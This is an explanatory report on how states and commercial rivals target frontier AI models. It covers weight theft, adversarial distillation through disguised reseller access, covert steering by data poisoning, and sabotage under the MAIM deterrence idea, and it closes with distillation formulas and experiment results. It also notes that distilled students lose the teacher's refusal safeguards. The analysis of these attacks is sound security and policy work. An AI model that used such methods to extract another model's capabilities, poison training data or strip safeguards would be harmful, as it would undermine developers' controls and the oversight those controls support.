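# State and adversary interest in frontier AI models: extraction, steering and whether the pressure grows with capability

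## What states and rivals want from a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The best-known ones are American and include Claude (made by Anthropic), GPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI, now SpaceXAI). Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI follow some months behind, and they publish many of their models for anyone to download. Frontier models can write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. They are also expensive to build, so outsiders have good reason to go after one that already exists. Some try to steal it or copy its capabilities, while others want to influence its answers or who may use it. These outsiders include intelligence services, commercial rivals and the developer's home government.

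It is hard to establish whether this pressure grows as models improve, even though growth seems natural to expect. "Pressure" covers several quite different activities, and most of the people who count them have a stake in the result.

### How a model is made and served

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes model development as a series of stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the model over this material for weeks or months, and an algorithm corrects the model's mistakes by adjusting the strength of the connections inside its network. The numbers that record those strengths are called weights. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by training it further on examples from one field, or by rewarding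 good answers and penalising bad ones. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A frontier model is stored as a file, and whoever holds the file can run the model and alter it. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimates that the file is likely several terabytes for today's leading models, which would fit on one large consumer hard drive. Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

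Customers normally don't have access to the file containing a model's weights. They send requests through an API, a paid interface, to computers that the company controls, and receive only the answer. The company can therefore watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model gives up those controls by publishing the file.

Many recent models also produce a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Bengio and colleagues call this technique "chain of thought" and credit it with large gains on hard math and science problems. Companies now mostly hide the full trace from customers. The trace shows how the model reached its answer, which makes it unusually good material for training someone else's model.

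### Five things an outsider may want

The weights are the most valuable target. A thief who gets them has the model's capabilities without the research team, the months of work or the cost of training, and can modify the model or build on it, as Toner points out. The thief still needs chips to run it. If a company keeps its weights private, a state or rival has to steal them, by network intrusion or with an insider's help, and success depends heavily on the company's security.

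The capability that shows in a model's outputs is an easier target. Anyone who can buy answers can collect them and train another model on them. This is called distillation, and the two models are called the "teacher" and the "student". Most distillation is innocent. Google, for example, makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones. Distillation becomes adversarial when someone does it at scale against the terms set by the teacher's owner, usually through disguised access. That access often comes through a "transfer station", a reseller that relays requests and hides who sent them. Toner stresses that nobody can take a whole model this way. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip parts of the work. Bengio and colleagues add that it cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher.

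States and rivals also want design secrets, which include the model's architecture, the training recipe, practical know-how and ideas nobody has tried yet. Toner notes that such a secret may fit in a few sentences, perhaps one, and that researchers often take it with them when they change employers. Training datasets and chip designs are also in this category, although a stolen chip design is of limited use to anyone without access to a leading-edge factory. These secrets invite espionage and aggressive hiring, and a leak is much harder to notice than a transfer of several terabytes.

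Outsiders may also want to steer a model, which means changing what it says or will do to suit them, without wanting to own it. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026. A government that could change how those systems describe a war or a border would reach a large audience, most of whom would never know about the change. Steering can be covert, as when someone plants text where a model will train on it or retrieve it (data poisoning), or open, as when a legislature writes a law about what chatbots may say.

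Finally, states and rivals want access to the model. A hacking group that wants help with its code needs only an account, not the weights, and may get one through a false identity or a hijacked or resold subscription. Governments also want the power to grant or deny access. They can forbid sales to a rival country, ban a foreign model at home, or press a developer to serve government agencies on the government's terms.

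These goals can partly substitute for one another. A company that cannot get a rival's weights may settle for its outputs. Publishing the weights removes the reason to steal them and most of the reason to collect outputs through disguised accounts, but the developer can still keep the training recipe secret, and others can still influence the model's behaviour.

### Who is interested

A foreign state may want any of the five, for intelligence, for military use or to control what its own population reads. A commercial rival mostly wants to catch up cheaply, and it may well be based in the same city as its target. A company with ties to a state has a rival's motives and may also have obligations to a government.

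The developer's own government also belongs on this list, though much of what it does is lawful and open. Toner observes that, historically, technologies of such strategic importance were developed under the auspices of the US government and firms close to it. Frontier AI has developed entirely within private industry, and Congress and the executive branch have little visibility into it. The US government therefore wants to know, first of all, what the models can do, what goals companies train them to pursue, and how much of the companies' own research AI already does. It also has tools that no foreign intelligence service has, such as contracts, licences and legal orders.

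The hardest distinction to draw is between a foreign state and a company that operates under its laws. By default, international law does not hold a state responsible for the conduct of private parties. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility, however, the conduct counts as the state's own if the person or group was in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.

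The strongest official accusation so far to set against that test is the joint advisory on distillation by NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). In it, the three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of mass distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness". But a government can know about a practice, welcome it and benefit from it without having ordered it. China's foreign ministry called the charges "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Neither the accusation nor the denial settles the matter, since both governments have an interest in how people see Chinese AI.

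The party that orders an act may also not be the one that ends up with the proceeds. Cory (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission on China, describes a standing duty on Chinese firms to cooperate with intelligence work, with no independent court to review the state's access to their data and no disclosure rule to reveal when access happens. If that is right, a capability that a company took for purely commercial reasons could pass to the state later, and outsiders would have no way to tell. Cheng and Lim (2025), two legal scholars, give reasons to doubt that Chinese AI firms are simply arms of the state. They studied the Chinese government as a customer of AI firms and found legal and institutional limits on data sharing, and that firms often had reasons to prefer non-government data. This doesn't really contradict Cory, because Cheng and Lim reject the idea that the state hands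 its data freely to favoured firms, while Cory is worried about firms' data reaching the state.

The ties also differ from firm to firm. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank concerned with technological rivalry with China, found documented state use and research for DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot AI. Evidence that Moonshot did something is therefore not enough to show that China did it.

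### Measuring attention

Attention here means the money and effort an outside party directs at a model. Nobody publishes a budget for stealing AI, so observers rely on proxies. They can count attempts, such as intrusions, campaigns or fraudulent accounts, and measure volume in requests or tokens (the word fragments that models read and produce). They can also list official acts, such as laws, bans, indictments and public warnings, and can sometimes estimate the money, staff and computing power involved.

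These measures can't be converted into a common unit. One intrusion that reaches the weights may matter more than ten million chatbot exchanges. Even as a measure of volume, the number of exchanges is imprecise, since one exchange may contain a few dozen tokens or many thousands.

A worse problem is that the numbers come from the companies, which can count only the attempts they catch and choose which figures to publish. SCSP warns that the distillation figures are allegations by the providers that nobody has independently verified, and that they are lower bounds covering different periods. Toner noted in April 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported distillation by Chinese firms, and that Anthropic's report was the most detailed. A high count for Claude may therefore mean that Claude attracts more attention, or that Anthropic looks harder or reports more of what it finds.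 Official acts are easier to date and check, but their timing depends on the political calendar as well as the technology.

The effort a company puts into distillation is also a poor guide to what it gains. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development. Toner, writing five months earlier from public information, thought distillation was unlikely to be even the primary reason the companies keep up. The number of requests can't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't measure what the companies learned from the answers.

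### Measuring capability

Capability is better measured. The usual measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, which combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Combining them is necessary because each benchmark soon stops separating good models, once they all score near 100%.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

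$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI fits capability, difficulty and slope together, using only benchmark results. The fitted capability, $C_m$, is the model's ECI.

Epoch AI fixed the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. How much a given difference matters depends on the task. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of about 145, but moving from 145 to 150 raises a model's expected score from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. When the index launched, five points also corresponded roughly to a doubling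 of the length of task a model could finish, as measured by the research group METR.

Three quantities are easy to confuse: absolute capability, which is the model's score; capability lead, which is how far the model exceeds the best alternative the interested party already has; and popularity, which is how many people use it. Epoch AI's dated scores show how far the first two can diverge. The table gives the difference in score between the best American and the best Chinese model released by each date.

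| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 3.0 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 144.8 | 5.2 |
| 31 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | 8.6 |
| 30 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | 10.7 |
| 13 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 |

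Absolute capability rose at every step, while the lead more than tripled and then halved in under four months. Chinese companies' interest should have kept climbing through the summer of 2026 if it follows absolute capability, and eased if it follows the lead. In principle this could distinguish the two explanations, but extraction may itself shrink the lead. The American agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores cannot separate home-grown progress from gains due to distillation.

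A lead can also be measured in time. The first American model to score above Kimi K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out a little over four months earlier. The lead is longer in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model matches the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. A state that wants a hacking tool may care about the cybersecurity figure and ignore the general one. The leading model also differs by field. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra is two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it on software.

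Small differences in score deserve little weight. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8 and the one for Kimi K3 from 154.7 to 159.7, so they just overlap. Scores can also shift as new results come in, so it is unsafe to compare values from different dates. Lee, for example, puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while Mantell and Stewart put it at 166. Developers can also tune a model to the tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, and if so, the table understates the American lead. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

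There is no comparable data on popularity. The figure of 700 million weekly users combines the leading systems, so it can't be used to rank them. This gap is important because popularity should matter a lot to anyone who wants to steer what people read, but hardly at all to someone trying to steal the weights. The most capable models also tend to come from companies with very large user bases, so a government that pressures one of these companies may be reacting to the size of its audience rather than the capability of its model.

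## Why a more capable model might, or might not, be a more attractive target

An outsider deciding whether to target a model has to weigh the likely gain against the effort and risk of trying. Greater capability can change both sides of that comparison, and it does not always make the attempt more worthwhile.

### The attacker's payoff

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, set out a simple version of the calculation. Suppose a target is worth $V$, the attacker spends $C$ on the attempt, and the attempt succeeds with probability $p$. The expected payoff is

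$$p \cdot V - C$$

A rational attacker goes ahead only if the probability $p$ is greater than $C/V$. This probability rises as the attacker spends more and falls as the defender spends more.

An extra unit of effort is worthwhile to an attacker only if the increase in the chance of success, $p$, multiplied by the target's value, $V$, is at least one unit. If the target is worth 100, the extra unit must raise the chance of success by at least one percentage point. If the target is worth 200, half a percentage point is enough. So if better models are worth more, attackers should put more effort into each attempt, which a count of attempts wouldn't show.

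Guo and colleagues assume for simplicity that the attacker gains exactly what the owner loses. This works for stolen money but not for AI models, since a company still has its model after someone copies the weights. What matters for the attacker's decision is the value to the attacker, and that is less than the full worth of the model, because no attacker starts from nothing. A Chinese AI company has its own models, and a hacking group can download an open-weight one. The gain is therefore the value of the target, $T$, minus the value of the best alternative the attacker already has, $A$:

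$$p \cdot (T - A) - C$$

Suppose a target model is worth 100 to an attacker, an alternative is worth 40, and an attempt to steal the target costs 8 and has a 0.2 chance of success. The expected gain is 0.2 × (100 − 40) − 8 = 4, so the attempt is worthwhile. If someone then publishes a better open-weight model and the alternative rises to 70, the expected gain falls to 0.2 × (100 − 70) − 8 = −2. The attempt is no longer worthwhile, even though the target is as capable and as well defended as before. If the developer then releases a model worth 130, the gap is 60 again and the expected gain returns to 4. Stealing the frontier model is then only as attractive as it was at the start, although the model is worth 30% more.

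In this example only the capability lead matters. But the numbers are amounts of value, not ECI scores, and value may grow faster than the score. Suppose a model's value doubles with every five points on the index. If a model at 145 is worth 100, a rival at 140 is worth 50, and the gap is 50. Ten points later, the models are at 155 and 150 and are worth 400 and 200, so the gap is 200, although the lead is still five points. If value grows this way, absolute capability matters as well as the lead. How fast value actually grows is an open question, and probably differs between a company selling chatbots and an agency looking for software flaws.

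A thief that has already stolen one model gains little from stealing a minor update and may do better to wait until the developer pulls ahead again. Theft attempts may therefore cluster around major releases.

The formula fits extraction best. The capability gap matters much less to someone who wants to steer a chatbot's answers, because they aren't trying to replace a weaker model with a stronger one.

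### Why attention might rise

The most direct argument is that better models are worth more to steal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, and that this attracts attackers from amateur hackers to nation-states. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 US intelligence assessment that named AI as a priority target for foreign intelligence services, and says this trend intensified through 2025 as frontier models became more capable and commercially valuable.

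This claim is close to the hypothesis in question, but Gekker and colleagues give no figures for it, and they name two causes, capability and commercial value, that rose together. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from their recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND, the American research organisation that co-produced the paper, had independent reviewers check the paper with the conflict in mind. The claim is probably best treated as informed opinion.

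Gekker and colleagues also note that an attacker weighs the punishment it expects. The United States has never said how it would respond to the theft of a model, and they want it to adopt a deterrence strategy that would make theft look less worthwhile. But they warn that a government that publicly calls its AI systems strategic assets may advertise both their value and their vulnerability. An official announcement could then draw more attention to a model, and the model's capability would be only an indirect cause.

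#### Thresholds

A model's value to an attacker may also rise in jumps. A hacking group gains little from a model that is slightly better at finding software flaws, but a great deal from the first model that can find and exploit them without expert help. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, worry about abilities of this kind, especially in AI hackers and virologists that would make catastrophic attacks easier for rogue actors. In the worked example, the attempt is worthwhile only if the developer is more than 40 ahead of the alternative. If the lead stays at 30, the attempt is never worthwhile, however far both advance, but it becomes worthwhile if a single new ability raises the lead to 50.

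Governments may also react to capability thresholds. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect governments to become more involved in AI as it gains military and economic importance. Their research questions include which dangerous capabilities a government will want to control alone, and when developers might reach them. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt AI development.

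The first developer to cross a capability threshold does not keep its lead for long, because competitors cross it too. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight models trail the top closed ones by six to seven months, so the extra gain from stealing a hacking tool may last only about half a year. If so, extraction attempts should rise sharply and then fall back. Laws and official restrictions prompted by the same threshold could last much longer.

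#### Fear of a decisive lead

A state may want to stop a model rather than obtain it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. Barnett and Scher draw partly on his account for one of their scenarios, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide.

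Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a superpower watching such a race would sabotage its rival's project before the rival's lead became insurmountable, by means that could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each side holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects the other to sabotage the attempt.

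The payoff formula can represent this if the gain is defined as the loss the saboteur hopes to avoid. Suppose a state puts that loss at 1,000. A 5% chance of preventing it is worth 50, so a covert operation that costs 8 is worthwhile. An open strike with the same chance of success is not worthwhile if the likely retaliation raises its cost to 60. Fear of a decisive lead should therefore produce a lot of espionage and covert interference before any open attack. Much of this activity would target research staff, data centres and training runs, since the aim is to act before the dangerous model exists.

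Most critics of MAIM doubt that it would be stable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that its red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, that sabotage may not stop a project, and that the huge stakes and uncertainty make each side's calculation volatile. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to observe one another's progress. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to look in and interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the theory in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that the impulse to sabotage would exist anyway and that the right safeguards could turn it into deterrence.

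These objections do little to weaken the prediction about attention. A state that cannot see what its rival is doing has more reason to spy, and MIRI agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that states cannot be expected to sit idle. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), raises two more serious problems. The argument depends on China expecting near-total disempowerment if the United States reaches superintelligence alone, and the paper records the counterargument that influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that doesn't believe in the danger has little reason to run the risks of sabotage.

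*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) finds that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If this is right, the most hostile attention might fall on the second-place project as it catches up with the leader.

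### Why attention might not rise

Ord (2025), an Oxford philosopher, gives a reason in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* why stolen weights might not become more valuable as models improve. Developers can get better answers from the same weights by using more computing power for inference (running a model, as opposed to training it), for instance by letting the model reason for longer.

Suppose training stalls at about the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while inference grows a hundredfold. By Ord's rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training, so users would see an improvement equivalent to roughly 25 times more training. Stealing the model file, however, would save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-scale model, which Ord estimates is falling about fourfold a year. A saving worth 100 today would be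 worth about 6 in two years. The thief would also have to pay for the inference, which at anything like the scale of today's leading services would cost far more than the training avoided.

The argument is strongest for a commercial rival that wants to serve millions of customers. It is much weaker for an intelligence service with a few hard problems, which could afford a large bill for each. Ord also notes that users of open-weight models would face the same inference costs. A thief's alternative to stealing a model would therefore become less attractive too, and the stolen model's advantage over it need not shrink.

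The conclusion may reverse if developers use the extra inference during training. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. Two copies of the model played 25,000 games against each other with the help of a compute-intensive search through possible moves. DeepMind then trained the model to predict what the search would have recommended. This put the results of the computation into the weights, so anyone who stole the weights would get those results too. An outsider can also train a model on answers that another company used heavy inference to produce, so heavy inference may make outputs a more attractive target even where it makes weights a less attractive one.

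A regulator who looks only at training computation could also overlook a model that becomes more capable by using more inference. The EU's AI Act and a since-revoked US executive order both placed special duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computation, $10^{25}$ operations in the EU and $10^{26}$ in the United States. Ord notes that a model trained with only $10^{24}$ operations, below both thresholds, might perform like one trained with $10^{27}$ if it used 10,000 times as much inference.

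#### Defences

Better security can cancel the effect of higher value. In the original example, halving the chance of success to 0.1 reduces the payoff from 4 to 0.1 × 60 − 8 = −2, the same result as improving the alternative from 40 to 70. If the target's value then rises to 130 while the alternative stays at 40, the gain from success is 90, but the payoff is only 0.1 × 90 − 8 = 1. The model is worth more but is a less attractive target than in the original example, because its developer also improved security.

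It is doubtful that security is keeping pace with model capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Defences may therefore deter amateurs but do little against states, which RAND researchers rank as the best-resourced attackers.

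Guo and colleagues expect AI progress to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because it raises the chance of success for a given amount of effort. An attacker can fail many times with little consequence, whereas a defender has to test every fix before installing it and catch every intrusion. Guo and colleagues think the balance may shift towards defenders in the long run, since they can use AI to find and repair flaws systematically. In the meantime, more capable models could make every target easier to attack, including the companies that built them.

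### When attackers can choose between targets

One company's defences also affect the others. Researchers study this with security games, in which a defender spreads limited protection over several targets and an attacker picks one. In the usual version, a Stackelberg game, the defender commits first and the attacker chooses after seeing the defences. US authorities have used such models to schedule dog patrols at Los Angeles airport and air marshals on flights.

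*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) analyses what happens when targets belong to different owners, as AI models do. In its simplest model, all targets are equally valuable, each owner chooses a probability of protecting its own, and the attacker strikes the target with the lowest probability. An owner can therefore divert the attack by protecting its target slightly more than the others protect theirs. Every owner has this incentive, so they all increase protection until every target is fully protected, which may be far more protection than is good for them as a group.

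Suppose ten owners each have a target worth 100, and full protection costs each owner 20. There is only one attack, so without protection the group would lose 100. But each owner buys protection to avoid being the victim, so together they spend 200.

The same displacement appears in *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (2023), where each owner also has preferences about which target the attacker hits. In its example, extra security officers in a crowded area may be unable to stop a determined terrorist, but they can push the attack to somewhere with fewer people.

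AI models differ in value, so an attacker has to compare payoffs as well as defences. The target worth 100 has a payoff of 4. If another company has a model worth only 90 but guards it less well, so that an attempt costs the same 8 and succeeds with probability 0.4, the payoff is 0.4 × 50 − 8 = 12. The weaker model is therefore the better target, and the stronger one would have to be worth 140 to be equally attractive. The most capable model won't necessarily receive the most attacks, even if every attacker wants capability.

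This applies only to attackers who have to choose between targets. Lou and colleagues observe that the attacker's limited resources link otherwise separate targets. A large intelligence service can pursue several AI companies at once, and so can a company that collects answers through their APIs. The targets also may not be separate. When a successful attack can spread from one to another, Lou and colleagues find that owners may invest too little in security, because part of the benefit goes to other owners. AI companies rent from some of the same cloud providers and hire one another's staff, so a weakness at one can expose another.

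Attackers may also want something other than the model's capability. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) gives a target's propaganda value as an example of something that can matter to an attacker but hardly at all to the defender. A breach of a famous chatbot would get more publicity than a breach of a more capable model that few people have heard of.

### Five rival predictions

These arguments lead to five different accounts of what attention follows.

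| Attention follows | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute capability | Attention grows with each stronger model, even while competitors catch up | Attention falls while scores keep rising |
| Capability lead | Attention concentrates on the front-runner in each field and eases when a good substitute appears | A model draws as much attention after competitors match it as before |
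| A threshold | Attention stays fairly flat, then jumps when a model first gains a particular ability | Attention grows smoothly with small improvements |
| Popularity | A weaker model with many users draws more attention than a better one with few | A capable model with hardly any users draws heavy attention |
| Ease of access | Attention goes to cheap or poorly guarded models and moves when a provider tightens its controls | Attackers persist with a well-guarded model although a similar one is easier to reach |

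Capability scores, user numbers and geopolitical tension have all risen together for several years, so a rise in attempts to extract or steer models fits almost any of these explanations. Cases where the explanations predict different things are more useful as evidence, such as the narrowing of the American lead in the summer of 2026. Another such case is a model that a company has built but not released. It has no public users and is hard to reach, so if popularity or ease of access drove states' interest, they would show little interest in it. If they put great effort into it anyway, they are probably after its capability or afraid of what it will do for its owner.

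The explanation may also differ by type of pressure. Steering may depend on a model's popularity, and hacking groups' choice of model for help with their code on ease of access. Stealing weights is difficult and risky, so it makes most sense for a model with a large lead. The combined total of these pressures would rise as the industry grew, and an observer could easily mistake that rise for a response to absolute capability.

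Ease of access is particularly hard to test with companies' own figures. A provider that tightens its controls may drive attackers away but still report more of them, because it catches attempts it used to miss. To tell whether the attackers gave up or moved to another provider, an observer would also need other providers' figures, collected in the same way before and after the change.

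## How distillation transfers capability from one model to another

In the payoff formula, a successful attacker gets the full value of the target model. That is true of a thief who has the weights, but a company that distils a rival's model gets only part of its capability. How much it gets depends on what it can collect from the rival's model and how much its own model can learn from that.

### From probabilities to text

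Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked at Google and wanted to compress large, slow networks into small ones that were cheap enough to serve to many users. An image classifier gives every possible label a probability, and the probabilities of the wrong labels contain useful information. For a picture of a BMW, it might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. Ratios like this show how the large network (the teacher) generalises, and the small network (the student) can learn from them.

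The trouble is that such small probabilities have almost no effect on training. Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a setting called temperature, written here as $\tau$. The network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each answer and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a picture of a handwritten 2 gets scores of 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 1 for "7". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01%. At a temperature of 5, they are 68%, 21% and 11%, and the student can now learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

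Training then minimises a loss with two terms:

$$L = -\,w\,\tau^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i \;-\; (1-w)\log q^{*}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at the higher temperature, and $q^{*}$ is the probability the student gives the correct answer at a temperature of 1. The first term is smallest when the student matches the teacher, and the second falls as $q^{*}$ rises. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with most of the weight $w$ on the first term. The factor $\tau^2$ makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

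On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained only on the correct labels, but 74 when also trained to match the large network's outputs. In another run, every 3 was removed from the smaller network's training data. After its bias against answering "3" was corrected, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for other digits.

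Customers of a frontier model normally don't get these probabilities. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, but the API returns only the token it chose. The student therefore trains on the teacher's text. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, describe a typical loss, which in full is

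$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The loss is high wherever the student gave a low probability to the teacher's next token. Training on the teacher's text alone discards information about which other tokens the teacher gave a high probability. Developers can partly make up for that by collecting more text, especially text in which the teacher works through a problem.

### What a developer can use a teacher for

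*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four uses of a teacher model. The most familiar is generating synthetic data. A developer prompts the teacher to write tasks, answers or sequences of actions, and can target one skill by choosing what to ask for. The developer can also collect the teacher's reasoning traces. Both kinds of text can be used in pre-training or in supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate good solutions.

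In data cleaning, the teacher model checks material the developer already has. It can remove duplicates and junk before pre-training, or spot a subtle reasoning error in a worked solution.

The teacher can also grade the student's work during reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever earned a good mark. A simple program can check a sum, but judging the conversion of a whole codebase to another programming language takes a very capable grader. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, notes that an attacker may also ask the teacher to explain its marks. The explanation reveals what the teacher counts as an error and how it weighs different factors.

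Unlike the other uses, grading lets the student learn from its own attempts, so it does not have to copy the teacher's way of working. The uses also reinforce one another. A student that has imitated good solutions will solve more problems in reinforcement learning, as CNAS points out, and so has more successes to learn from.

Distillation doesn't copy the teacher's weights, so the student's developer needs a base model and chips for further training. The Frontier Model Forum says the student's capability depends partly on how many outputs the developer can get and how much computing power is available. The teacher's safeguards don't automatically transfer, so a student can learn to find software flaws without learning to refuse dangerous requests as its teacher does.

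### How much text is 16 million exchanges?

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude by three Chinese companies. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange, far more than an ordinary chat message. CNAS compares this total with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1. Lambert's estimate is 23 to 63 times as large.

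CNAS also claims that each company's share would exceed the R1 set "by orders of magnitude" even if the three divided the total. An equal split gives each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the R1 set, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The real split was very uneven, since Anthropic counted only 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek and 13 million for MiniMax. If the average exchange was the same length for each company, DeepSeek's share would be 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 set, and MiniMax's would be 120 to 325 billion.

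These amounts are large for fine-tuning but not for pre-training, where Toner describes collections of several trillion words. They are also a poor measure of what the students learned. A long exchange may be mostly a document the customer sent, and a grading request may return a long answer when the developer needs only the mark. Some answers will be wrong or repetitive. But a small set of well-chosen solutions to hard problems could be more useful than a huge set of easy ones, and CNAS thinks distilled tokens are likely to be unusually valuable because developers can aim them at skills that public data doesn't teach.

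The number of exchanges a developer has with a model may not show how much it gains from distillation. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude of the three developers and still made some of China's most powerful models. This isn't decisive, since Anthropic could see only the use of Claude that it detected, and DeepSeek may have drawn on other teacher models.

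### Measured gains

Measuring the effect of distillation cleanly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders can't do this, according to CNAS, because they have neither the base model nor the data, and the training runs would be very expensive. Comparing finished models runs into the problem that SCSP raised about benchmark scores. For example, Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, than on ARC-AGI. Distillation could explain that, but so could a decision to spend scarce resources on commercially useful skills.

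Epoch AI compared some publicly available distilled models and found meaningful improvements on specific benchmarks. CNAS cites this work to support its case but calls the measurements limited.

The most detailed recent experiment comes from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026. OpenAI had an "Astra-class" teacher, from its most capable line of models, do programming and defensive cybersecurity work. It then trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries of the teacher's reasoning that customers can see and the other on the exact traces. Both students then had a light round of reinforcement learning. The scores below, from the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026), show how the students did on two cybersecurity tests when allowed about 520,000 output tokens.

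| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
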